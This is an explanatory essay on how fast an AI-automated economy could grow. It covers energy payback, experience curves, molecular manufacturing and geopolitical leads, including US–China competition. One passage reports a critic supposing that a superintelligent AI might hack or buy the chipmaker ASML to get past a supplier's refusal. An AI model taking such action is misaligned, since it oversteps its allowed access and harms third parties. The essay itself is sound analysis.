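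Solar and nuclear plants slow growth because they need more capital for the same electricity, and the economy has to build that capital before it can use the power. Solar panels alone would allow a growth rate of 0.68, but they can't realistically power factories that run all night. Four hours of battery storage wouldn't cover a night either, so a purely solar economy would need more batteries or have to stop some machines after dark. A real grid could do better by mixing solar with wind, nuclear and some gas.

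Binder may also underestimate the electricity required. He assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel, since electric motors waste much less energy than engines do. That makes sense for a truck, but electricity saves much less energy when it replaces the fuel that heats a furnace. Making steel and cement takes a lot of heat, and a fast-growing economy would make a lot of both.

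The summary of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives faster growth than the paper's own energy calculations do. To allow for poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, the paper doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel extraction, which gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year, or 0.59 after construction lags. But its separate calculations give 0.45 for solar power and 0.50 for nuclear, or about 0.40 and 0.44 with the same lags. At those rates the economy would double every 19 to 21 months instead of every 14. If people also consumed half of the output, doubling would take more than three years.

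Energy is therefore the most important material limit with present technology. It would lower the growth rate by a third to a half, and would do so early. Cheaper power would reduce this loss, but the estimates of about a year per doubling depend on either fossil fuels or better technology.

The final limits, energy and land, are much further away. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Those limits would allow roughly hundredfold growth even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently. At a doubling every 20 months, that would take about eleven years.

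### Who would buy it all?

Another reader argued that as long as people control the economy, it can't grow faster than their wish for more things, and asked who would want a new car every other day.

Limited demand wouldn't slow growth much for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even without new products. In his example of an economy that reinvests half its output, consumption would rise tenfold in about five and a half years, or about eleven with the slower growth rates for solar and nuclear power.

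People also need money to buy things. If machines did all the work, the income would go to the machines' owners, and people without savings or government support would have none. Total demand wouldn't have to fall, since the owners could spend the money on themselves or on more machines, but the economy might produce yachts and robot factories instead of ordinary houses.

Demand for robot factories is less secure than demand for houses, because companies build robot factories only if they expect to sell the robots. If most of their customers are other companies building robot factories, each company's sales depend on the others continuing to expand. A loss of confidence could then leave new plants idle, as happens in ordinary investment booms.

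Governments can keep buying even without consumer demand. A country that fears its neighbour can order more drones every year, and other readers pointed out that arms races and attempts to remake the world have no natural limit. The reader who had asked about the cars reasonably replied that these were special cases, not the normal course of an economic boom. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another, but that depends on rivalry continuing. Without it, people who were already rich might prefer to stop the growth, or governments might agree to stop it.

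People might also insist on buying some services, such as therapy or teaching, from other people. They still pay to watch humans play chess, although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pessimistic case in which a quarter of all tasks must be done by humans for this reason and σ is only a third. They find that output could still rise eightfold if workers freed by automation moved into those tasks. Even if such preferences held back GDP, the production of energy, chips and weapons could keep growing.

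Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that a preference for human work would prevent growth of 30% a year, their definition of explosive growth. After weighing all the objections they review, they put the chance of such growth this century at about 50% if AI can do nearly all work. Weak demand seems unlikely to prevent the first tenfold increase in physical production, as long as ordinary people get some of the income or governments do the buying. Beyond that, growth would depend increasingly on whether the machines' owners had a reason to want more machines.

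## How short doubling times could become

The estimate of about a year per doubling assumes that robots keep running factories that people designed for people. Better methods could make an automated economy grow much faster, but the evidence gets thinner with each step away from today's industry:

| Step | Shortest doubling time | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging methods that already exist | 4 to 8 months | Production statistics, with several rough adjustments |
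| Learning from ever more production | Gets shorter with time; ten doublings in about 5 years | Past cost trends, extended far beyond their range |
| Power systems close to physical limits | 10 days to a month, for energy supply only | Physics and a paper design |
| Molecular manufacturing | Hours to days | Theory, with no working device |

### Methods that suit machines

Binder expects growth to be considerably faster once production methods suit machines. In the third part of his series, he calculates how much faster, using only techniques that companies use or have used.

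His most certain saving comes from dropping things that only people need, such as offices and payroll departments. This alone gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year, or a doubling every nine and a half months, even after allowing for transport and for construction at the fastest speeds on record.

Today's equipment also lasts longer than a fast-growing economy needs. A good machine might last 30 years, but an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in that time, so for nearly all of the machine's life its output would hardly matter to the economy. Suppose a sturdy machine costs $100 and loses 3% of its value a year, while a flimsy one that does the same work costs $80 and loses 10%. At an interest rate of 5%, the sturdy machine costs $8 a year in interest and wear, and the flimsy one costs $12. At an interest rate of 100%, the sturdy machine would cost $103 a year and the flimsy one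 $88.

It is uncertain how much cheaper companies could make each kind of equipment. Binder based the upper limits on engineering estimates from the AI model Claude, which were not based on measurements.

Some older production methods may allow shorter doubling times than modern ones. Since the 1940s, American manufacturers have replaced workers with more and better machines, which saves wages but ties up more capital for each tonne of product. Binder estimates that robots and computing could do a worker's job for about 8% of the worker's wage. At that cost, a mill with fifty workers and simple machinery could be more economical than one with five workers and a lot of expensive equipment. He calculates that if labour were free in both, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's.

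Binder therefore let a computer choose among the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare. Each choice is a package, so a 1972 aluminium smelter comes with 1972 builders and 1972 law firms. The main results, all with short construction times, are:

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods without offices and other human needs | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
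| The same, with better-run plants, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Old and new methods for the most comparable goods, without human needs | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Old and new methods for all 97 industries, with better-run plants and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

From these he estimates a central range for continuous growth of 100 to 200 percent a year, or one doubling every four to eight months. Every method in the calculation has worked somewhere, but nobody has used them all together. The fastest results also come from comparing goods that have changed a good deal since 1947.

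A larger problem is that the range depends on fossil fuels. For these methods, Binder didn't recalculate the effects of running short of oil. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he puts the growth rate of an economy without offices at 1.15 a year if construction takes no time. If the same economy runs on electricity from today's solar panels, the rate falls to 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months. So a country that wanted to double its economy every six months without burning enormous amounts of gas and coal would need better power technology first.

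### Getting better with practice

Makers of most goods get cheaper at it as they make more. An *experience curve* describes this as a regular fall in unit cost each time cumulative production, the total ever made, doubles. If it takes *n* doublings to halve the cost, then after *N* doublings

cost = starting cost × 2^(−*N*/*n*)

With *n* = 3, each doubling cuts the cost by about 21%.

*The Industrial Explosion* collects estimates of *n* from other industries. They range from 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy and 1 to 10 for chemicals, and the estimate for the whole economy is 3. Computer chips are far lower at 0.2, which means that their costs fell 32-fold with each doubling. The only estimate for robots is 1, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its raw data.

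If robots and their factories cost half as much to make, the same output builds twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar think this would happen after every one to five doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and the tenth takes six and a half weeks. All ten take about 5.4 years, compared with ten years at a constant growth rate.

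| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for ten doublings | Time for any number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 6 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 20 years |

The last column shows that the pattern has to break down, because no economy can double an unlimited number of times in six years. Davidson and Hadshar check whether it would break down too early to matter. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, more than 10,000 for each person alive. Getting there from the roughly 100,000 that existed when they wrote would take about 30 doublings. By then, the experience curves they consider plausible give doubling times of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the aggressive case. No factory could plausibly copy itself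 in under a second, so these numbers show only that Earth's energy wouldn't run out before doubling times got very short.

Practice would probably help less than this at first. Robot makers have made few robots, so they could double their cumulative production within months. But most of the capital in an automated economy would be buildings and machinery made from materials such as steel, which have been produced for much longer. If output of a material has grown 3% a year for generations, its makers have produced about 33 times their current yearly output. Even if they then doubled output every year, cumulative production would take about four and a half years to double, and yearly output would by then be 24 times as large.

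Construction also has to get faster. Otherwise, cheaper machines will sit idle until buildings are ready. In the earlier formula for construction lags, an economy with a half-year wait grew at 0.59 a year. If its machines became eight times cheaper and the wait stayed the same, growth would rise to only about 2.2 a year. The doubling time would fall from 14 months to a little under four, whereas an eightfold rise in growth would cut it to less than two.

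It's also unclear how much of the past improvement, if any, came from production. Output of most of these goods rose steadily for decades while researchers worked on them, so it's hard to separate the effect of making more from the effect of having more time to think. If the improvement came from having more time, squeezing ten doublings into five years would bring less improvement than the curves predict. AI could offset this by doing much more thinking per year, and it might learn more from each robot than human engineers do, since it could study recordings from every machine on every line. The 5.4-year figure is a fair illustration of how growth could speed up, but the starting pace and the three doublings are assumptions.

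### How fast a power system could copy itself

Whatever else an economy can do without, it needs energy, and power stations take energy to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, it pays back its energy in ten days. Even if everything else were free, an economy that ran on such panels couldn't grow faster than 0.1 a day, which is a doubling every seven days:

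maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

A large solar plant with today's silicon panels takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how short that time could become with decades of engineering but no exotic physics.

More efficient smelters wouldn't shorten doubling times much. After decades of effort, the best steel and aluminium plants already use at most about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires to turn ore into metal. Using less material would save much more. Most of the weight of today's solar panels helps them survive outdoors for 25 years, and they wouldn't need to last that long if the power supply doubled every few weeks.

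Binder's design is therefore a plastic film, more like the sheeting that farmers spread over vegetable beds than a solar panel. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and has to last one year. Machines would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light very well. In a sunny place, a square metre would deliver about 40 watts, averaged over day and night, and would take a little over a day to generate as much energy as went into the film itself.

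Making the cables and batteries takes more energy than making the film. Sending the power 1,000 kilometres and storing some of it overnight in iron-based batteries raises the energy payback time to about ten days. Over that distance, storage saves energy because a line that carries a steady current can be much thinner than one that carries the whole noon peak.

The factories that make all this take energy to build too. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, has to run for 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into building it. The faster an economy grows, the younger its factories are on average, and the less time each has had to earn back its cost. For the long-distance design with storage, Binder's figures give

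payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × *g*

where *g* is the growth rate per day. Since *g* can be at most 1 divided by the payback time, the two have to fit together, and they do at *g* = 0.054 a day. That is a doubling every 13 days, or 16 after adding the time for processing materials and building the factories:

| Design | Energy payback, without factories | Shortest doubling time, with factories and delays |
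|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, daytime only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daytime only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Materials would also spend time in trucks and warehouses. Binder finds that even with up to twelve days of transport and waiting at every step, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. As a check, he repeated the calculation for the long-distance design with factories as heavy as today's and got 32 days, not counting delays.

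No one has built this system, and a few of its parts don't yet exist at the necessary quality. One battery catalyst has to last a year but has run for only hundreds of hours in tests. Companies don't yet make double-layered perovskite cells at scale. Binder designed the system with help from Claude, which also estimated the weight and building time of the factories. But the total comes from dozens of separate estimates, so an error in one wouldn't change it much.

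The first material shortages would come after only two or three doublings of the world's power supply, when known reserves of iodine and caesium ran out. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder expects that other designs could do without caesium.

### Why the rest of the economy may be slower

A power system that can double in 16 days would not by itself let the whole economy double that fast. If energy were free and everything else stayed the same, Binder's estimate of the growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, or a doubling every five and a half months. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could keep up with much faster growth, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyse from physics alone.

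Chips illustrate the difficulty. Binder, writing as djbinder, proposed a larger chip industry as the remedy for long lead times, and this works when doublings take a year. But an advanced chip spends about 90 days on the production line, and an economy that doubled every 16 days would grow about 49-fold in that time. For chip output to keep pace, factories would have to start about 49 chips for every one they finished, and they would hold about twelve times as many unfinished chips as factories in a non-growing economy of the same size. If AI cut production time to 30 days, the economy would still grow almost fourfold in that time.

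For a whole economy with advanced but recognisable technology, a doubling time of a few months therefore seems easier to defend than one of a few weeks. A doubling time of weeks would require redesigning robots, chips and machine tools as drastically as Binder redesigned the solar panel.

### What living things show

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that future robot populations could double in days or weeks, based on how quickly animals reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, but Davidson and Hadshar prefer to compare robots with animals because animals have brains and can react to what they sense.

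These examples prove that matter can organise itself into complicated, mobile, self-copying things within days, but not that an industry could do the same. Fruit fly populations in a laboratory double quickly because people feed them, and the doubling time doesn't include the time it took to grow the food. Algae collect their own energy, but as Binder points out, they can't generate electricity, hold up a structure or send power anywhere. No organism carries out the slow steps of industrial production, which are smelting steel and making computer chips.

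Davidson and Hadshar suggest two ways around this. Small replicators might have an instinct that makes them stop breeding under certain conditions and start building larger machines, or they might take instructions from an AI. Either would add a second problem, because the replicators would then have to make everything a modern economy uses. The time this took would count towards the economy's doubling time, and it can't be estimated from fruit flies.

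Shrinking ordinary machines can also shorten their doubling time. If a lathe is a fifth of its normal size in every dimension and its cutting tool moves at the same speed, each cut takes a fifth of the time. The finished part weighs 125 times less, but so does the lathe. One rough estimate is that a whole machine shop at that scale would double every five weeks. However, furnaces and electric motors work less well at small sizes, and the miniature factory would eventually have to build full-sized goods.

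### Molecular manufacturing

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed an *assembler*, a machine small enough to guide individual molecules into place and so build almost any stable structure, including a copy of itself. His model was the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by joining small molecules in an order set by genetic instructions. Drexler wanted machines that could do something similar with much stronger materials.

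The example replicator in Drexler's book has about a billion atoms and can handle a million atoms a second, so it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The more technical *Nanosystems* (1992) describes something closer to a factory, in which tiny fixed machines make small parts and larger machines join them into bigger ones. Drexler calculated that a desktop system weighing about a kilogram could make about a kilogram of products an hour.

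A working assembler could speed up an industrial explosion because a single laboratory success might replace years of factory building. A robot company with a perfect prototype still needs gears, machine tools and a plant. An assembler would serve as its own machine tool, so anyone who had one could use it to make more.

The arithmetic of starting from one device is less daunting than it looks. A picogram is a trillionth of a gram, roughly the weight of a bacterium. Going from one picogram to one kilogram is a factor of 10^15, and

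log₂(10^15) ≈ 50 doublings

Another 20 doublings would turn the kilogram into a thousand tonnes. How long this takes depends entirely on the time per doubling:

| Time per doubling | First kilogram | First thousand tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 days | 3 days |
| 1 day | 50 days | 70 days |
| 1 week | nearly 1 year | 16 months |

A kilogram of separate microscopic devices would be a pile of dust, however, and couldn't make a robot arm. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, described how many tiny fabricators could work together in one frame that supplied them with power, cooling and instructions. Each stage would join the parts from the stage before. He argued that engineers could design such a factory, and many of its products, before the first fabricator existed, so the factory might follow the fabricator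 quite soon.

Phoenix's argument depends on the first fabricator working much as its designers had predicted. Occasional failures wouldn't matter much. If one copy in ten were defective, reaching a kilogram would take 54 generations instead of 50. But if a fabricator made, on average, less than one working copy before it broke, the population would shrink and there would be no factory. That could happen even if the first fabricator were a major scientific achievement.

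Energy would soon limit growth too. Suppose each kilogram of devices took as much energy to make as a kilogram of aluminium does today, about 76 megajoules, and the devices doubled daily. A little over a month after the first kilogram, they would be using as much energy as the whole world does now. From then on, they could grow only as fast as they could build new power supplies. Binder notes that if nanotechnology moved power across a country, it would need batteries and long cables like any other system, so its energy supply would still take weeks to double. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days if it could do everything where the sunlight fell. Molecular manufacturing could therefore shorten the early stages of growth far more than the later ones.

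### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he pointed out that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to produce about 30 grams. Making things in bulk would therefore require machines that could copy themselves, and Smalley thought chemistry ruled them out for two reasons.

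He called one of them "fat fingers". In a chemical reaction, an atom's behaviour depends on all the atoms around it, so a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control the reaction fully. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, and there wouldn't be enough room for them all. He called the other "sticky fingers", because an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and fail to come off.

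Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot, where it would react by ordinary chemistry, so they would not need to hold every atom nearby. Enzymes and ribosomes already guide molecules this way without being too fat or too sticky to work.

Drexler and Smalley exchanged open letters in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. Smalley argued that if Drexler's machines worked like enzymes, they would need water and could make the kinds of things that living cells make, but not steel or silicon chips. If they didn't use enzymes, Smalley argued, Drexler had to say what would replace them, because pushing two molecules together doesn't usually produce the desired reaction. Drexler answered that his designs used mechanical positioning in dry conditions, without enzymes.

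Smalley's claim that such machines are impossible seems too strong. In the same year as the letters, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. But they worked slowly, in a cold vacuum, and with only one material. Smalley also reasonably asked for a list of reactions that would reliably build something useful, at speed and without enzymes, and no experiment has met that demand.

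*A Matter of Size* (2006), a US National Research Council review requested by Congress, found that researchers could calculate how molecular manufacturing systems might perform in theory, but that nobody could reliably predict their speed, error rates or efficiency, or say which line of research would lead to them. The review did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. Twenty years later nobody has built an assembler, but few laboratories have tried, so the lack of progress is weaker evidence against the idea than it would be if many had.

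### Could AI skip most of the experiments?

Some people expect advanced AI to develop nanotechnology quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a superintelligent AI could design working nanotechnology and have existing laboratories do the little physical work required. On this view, the field has been slow because people find the design problem hard, and a much better designer would not find it hard.

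AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is the precedent people cite most often. It can predict the shape of many proteins in minutes, whereas measuring a single one often used to take months or years. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. No such collection exists for the reactions an assembler would need, so somebody would have to do the experiments to create one.

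Physicists know the equations that govern these reactions, so an AI could try to calculate the answers instead. Exact solutions take too much computing for all but the smallest molecules, and the faster approximations make errors. These approximations are commonly off by 0.1 electronvolts in the energy a reaction needs to start, which changes its predicted speed at room temperature about 50-fold. Drexler proposes choosing only reactions and parts with safety margins wide enough that errors of this size don't matter. That is sensible engineering, and a better designer could probably find more such reactions and parts. But wide margins protect less well against effects nobody has thought of than against errors the designer knows about.

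AI would certainly reduce the number of experiments. In the trial at Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 needed only six rounds of thousands of tests each to find a cheaper way to make a protein. But that laboratory could already make the protein and measure the result. The first tools for molecular manufacturing would have to be made with microscopes and chemistry that weren't designed for the job, and each new tool would depend on the previous one working.

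Running more tests in parallel doesn't shorten a sequence in which each test depends on the last. If developing molecular manufacturing took a thousand rounds in sequence, at a day each, it would take nearly three years, however clever the designer. Twenty rounds would take about three weeks. Nobody has got far enough to know which number is closer, so there is no good basis for estimating when molecular manufacturing could be developed, and little basis for ruling it out once AI is much better than people at research.

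## Who would gain from an early lead

When production doubles every year or faster, a country that starts slightly before its rivals can end up much larger than they are. If two countries of equal size grow at the same steady rate, but one starts earlier, then

leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months |
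|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 8 times | 64 times |

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At that pace, a two-year lead means only about 5% more output.

The large numbers in the table apply only once an economy has built the industries it needs for fast growth. In Binder's model of the changeover, the energy supply takes four to five years to double for the first time. If a follower started two years late, the leader would therefore have at most about 1.4 times the follower's energy supply at that point. The leader would be further ahead in machinery and robots, because those industries expand first.

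A country that makes a fifth of the world's output has 20 units to everyone else's 80. If the others don't grow, it matches their combined output after two doublings and passes it soon afterwards. Passing it takes a little over two years if the country's output doubles annually, or about seven years at the pace of Binder's changeover.

The others would probably not wait seven years to start growing. If they all started two years after the leader and then also doubled every year, the leader's share would rise from 20% to 50% and stay there. With a seven-month lead, it would rise to only 27%.

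### Why the largest economy might keep pulling ahead

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought post, thinks the leader's share could keep rising. He expects growth to speed up as an automated economy gets larger, and if each country's growth depends on its own size, the larger one grows faster. Suppose country A has 60 units of output and country B has 40, and each grows at a yearly rate, in percent, equal to its size. A starts at 60% a year and B at 40%. In general,

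output after *t* years = *Y* / (1 − 0.01 × *Y* × *t*)

where *Y* is the starting output. After one year A has 150 units and B has 67. After eighteen months A has 600 and B has 100, so A's share has gone from 60% to 86%. The formula gives infinite output for A after twenty months, so it can describe only a limited period of growth.

If countries trade freely, their growth depends on their combined size, so none pulls ahead. A country with 25% of world output, like the United States, couldn't outgrow the rest by cutting itself off, because the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and grow faster. Davidson concludes that the leader would need more than half of world output before it could pull ahead this way.

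He thinks the United States could use its lead in AI to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (This holds if US output rises eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from a third of it to eight thirds.) But Britain started from a tiny share and never came close to half. An alliance seems more realistic, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

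An alliance that gained an early lead could later split. If 51 of 100 equal members can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and a single country has a government that can stop parts of it from breaking away.

Binder's calculations use the same growth rate at any size, so they don't support the idea that bigger countries grow faster. Growth would speed up only if technology improved, as it would with an experience curve. The leader would keep that benefit to itself only if others couldn't copy what it had learned.

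### How quickly rivals can copy

AI software currently spreads quickly. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Chinese open models can do many of the same coding tasks as the leading commercial ones.

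How far open models lag behind the leader depends on the skill and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, which is closer to robot work. An analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. Even if the true lag is eight months, annual doubling would put the leader ahead by a factor of only 1.6.

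A country that downloads the leader's software still has to build the factories, and its suppliers of gears and machine tools may need to expand first. Industrial leads are therefore harder to copy than software leads, although a follower can save time by buying one of the leader's robots and taking it apart.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a critic who was one of the forecasters behind AI 2027 argued that copying would become far too slow for other countries to keep up. If superintelligent AI made one country's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because no humans would know the secrets.

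Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing. The critic answered that AI six months behind the leader's would be far less capable during an intelligence explosion. Davidson accepted that this could make copying too slow, but only for a while. Once software progress slowed, followers would have AI nearly as capable as the leader's, and if the industrial explosion still had years to run, they could catch up.

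They mostly disagree about how fast industry would grow in those first months. The critic thinks the leader could have more than half of the world's useful capital before anyone else's AI caught up. A country with a fifth of the total would need to double its capital twice in about six months to do that, even if no one else's grew. Nothing in today's production data suggests a changeover that fast. The critic's case depends on AI quickly inventing something like nanotechnology, and he puts the chance of that happening within three months between 5% and 50%.

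### Who has the factories and the materials

No country can make everything it needs. Davidson says that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output to a third of its previous level, in the leading country and everywhere else. A government that expected its economy to double every year might accept this, because it could recover the lost output in about 19 months. More probably, it would threaten to end trade to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

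Foreign suppliers would have bargaining power too. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, could refuse a bad offer and wait six months to deal with the leader's rival. The LessWrong critic thinks a superintelligent AI would get around this by hacking ASML, buying it or outbidding it for its suppliers. Any of these might get the leader some designs or parts, but the leader would still have to assemble a very complicated machine and make it work.

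The leader's own companies may be a bigger obstacle to keeping the lead at home. If American companies had the best AI, they could earn a great deal by selling its services to German factories, which already have the workers and machines. Davidson therefore expects most new manufacturing to happen outside the United States, even if the country is far ahead in AI. The robots would then be in Germany, which could tax them and whose engineers could study them. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, which might come from an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries or from a small group that had seized power in a coup.

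A single company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals, but it would start with far less capital. Forethought imagines an AI company that has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake the rest of the world in nine months. If it doubled every year, this would take almost nine years, during which the company would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI and stop any government from taking control of it. Davidson first considered this unlikely, but later thought it more plausible because AI might greatly improve physical technology before the company started building.

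A lead could also disappear later, if the leader used up the available land and energy on Earth. Its growth would then stop, and the others could catch up. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system could make its lead permanent. That would matter only after an enormous amount of growth on Earth, and nobody knows whether the first country to arrive could keep others out.

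### Whether rivals would allow it

Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, and the LessWrong critic sets the condition that nobody attacks or blockades the leader. The assumption that rivals won't intervene may be the weakest premise. A country would need several years to outgrow everyone else, and it would spend them building mines, power lines and factories that rivals could see by satellite and hit with missiles. A rival that expected to be helpless in five years would have a reason to act in the second year. Short of war, it could sabotage equipment or refuse to sell minerals.

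Nuclear weapons make the leader's position less secure, since a country with a tenth of the leader's industry can still destroy its cities. The leader could not use its larger industry to control a nuclear-armed opponent unless it first built defences that could stop nearly every missile. Fast production would help it build them, but nobody has shown that such a defence is possible.

### How output turns into military power

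Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from shells to drones, without workers to make them and with ever fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with automated industry could then have far more firepower than a much more populous country without it.

Civilian industry has switched to military production before, but how easily it can do so depends on the product. According to a presentation from NDIA, an American defence industry association, the United States built 230,000 trucks for its army between 1916 and 1918, ten times as many as existed when the war started. A car factory can make trucks almost immediately, but it can't make explosives. Although the combined American and European economies are many times the size of Russia's, their production of artillery shells less than doubled each year after the invasion of Ukraine.

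Davidson and MacAskill go further, claiming that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology. Thirty years is how long economies have recently taken to double. But countries with larger economies don't necessarily have more advanced weapons. American output is about eight times Britain's, or three doublings, so by the same reasoning British weapons would be 90 years behind. Doubling the number of existing factories, as in Binder's model, lets a country make twice as many drones but doesn't make the drones more advanced.

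The LessWrong critic gets a similar figure in a different way. If progress is 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and he thinks that over the last century a lead of 20 to 40 years would have let a small country beat a large one. This argument is better because it concerns technology directly, but it holds only if armies also test and build new weapons 100 times faster. A lead of a year or two would be less likely to let a country dictate terms to everyone else than to give it many more weapons and somewhat better ones.

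### The United States and China

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI models | Every model at the frontier since 2023 | Seven months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| AI chips | Most of the world's AI computing power, and allies that make the best chips | Far less computing power, and no supplier equal to ASML |
| Humanoid robots | Small numbers so far | Nearly all shipments |
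| Time to build a robot factory | Usually two years or more | Usually 10 to 12 months |

The first row comes from Epoch AI. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. The index counts 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, and about $286 billion of private American investment in AI. China leads in robots and in research, with 41% of the most influential papers.

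China also has an advantage in components, since it makes most of the world's batteries and the rare-earth magnets used in robot motors. But Japan has long been a leading maker of precision gears, which seem likely to run short first. If American allies are included, the industrial gap between China and the United States is much smaller than the count of humanoids suggests.

Part of China's strength comes from how its government spends money. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, the economic analyst Arthur Kroeber compares the government to a giant venture capital fund that chooses priorities and spends hundreds of billions of dollars subsidising fierce competition between local companies. It accepts large losses because a few companies succeed. China's many humanoid robot makers with few factory customers fit this pattern.

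American experts worry about the opposite problem. Bazilian and Matisek (2025), in *Operationalizing the National Defense Industrial Strategy for great power competition*, call the United States "an innovator without a foundation", because industrial capacity still limits military power. UC Irvine's *The American Edge* (2026) describes a book arguing that China's industry is on a wartime footing and the American defence industry is unprepared. But the book also argues that the rest of the American economy has enormous capacity and has rebuilt the country's arms industry under threat before.

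China would probably find it easier to close a seven-month gap in AI software than the United States would to reproduce China's network of suppliers. But China could have millions of robot bodies and too few chips to run them.

### Could authoritarian states lose in AI and win in industry?

Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build general AI and still win the race for industrial dominance. According to Davidson and colleagues, an explosion in software alone would most likely happen in the United States and could put power in very few hands, while one that needed new chip factories, mines and power stations would involve many more countries. They expect the second kind to favour places such as China and Saudi Arabia, which can expand industry quickly and have permissive rules.

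The slow start of the industrial explosion supports this argument. If the first doubling takes four years or more, being seven months late with the software is only a small disadvantage, and opening a factory a year sooner could more than make up for it.

But much of the advantage comes from China's industrial base rather than its political system. Saudi Arabia is an autocracy with plenty of energy but few machine-tool makers, while Japan and Germany are democracies with many. Democracies have also mobilised industry quickly when they felt threatened. American tank production grew much faster than Soviet production in the Second World War, although the Soviet Union started with more tank factories. China also depends on foreign customers, who could switch to other suppliers if they came to see its industry as a threat.

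The argument also depends on the AI race being nearly over when the industrial race begins. If the country ahead in AI kept using it to find better ways to build factories, that country could double its industry faster and eventually overtake a rival that started with more industry. China is therefore most likely to win the industrial race if general AI arrives soon, while China's industrial lead is large, and improves physical technology only slowly.

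### Rulers who no longer need their people

The same machines could change who holds power within a country. Binder argues that governments have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped to keep governments accountable. He writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", where rulers can often ignore their citizens because they have oil and don't depend on taxes.

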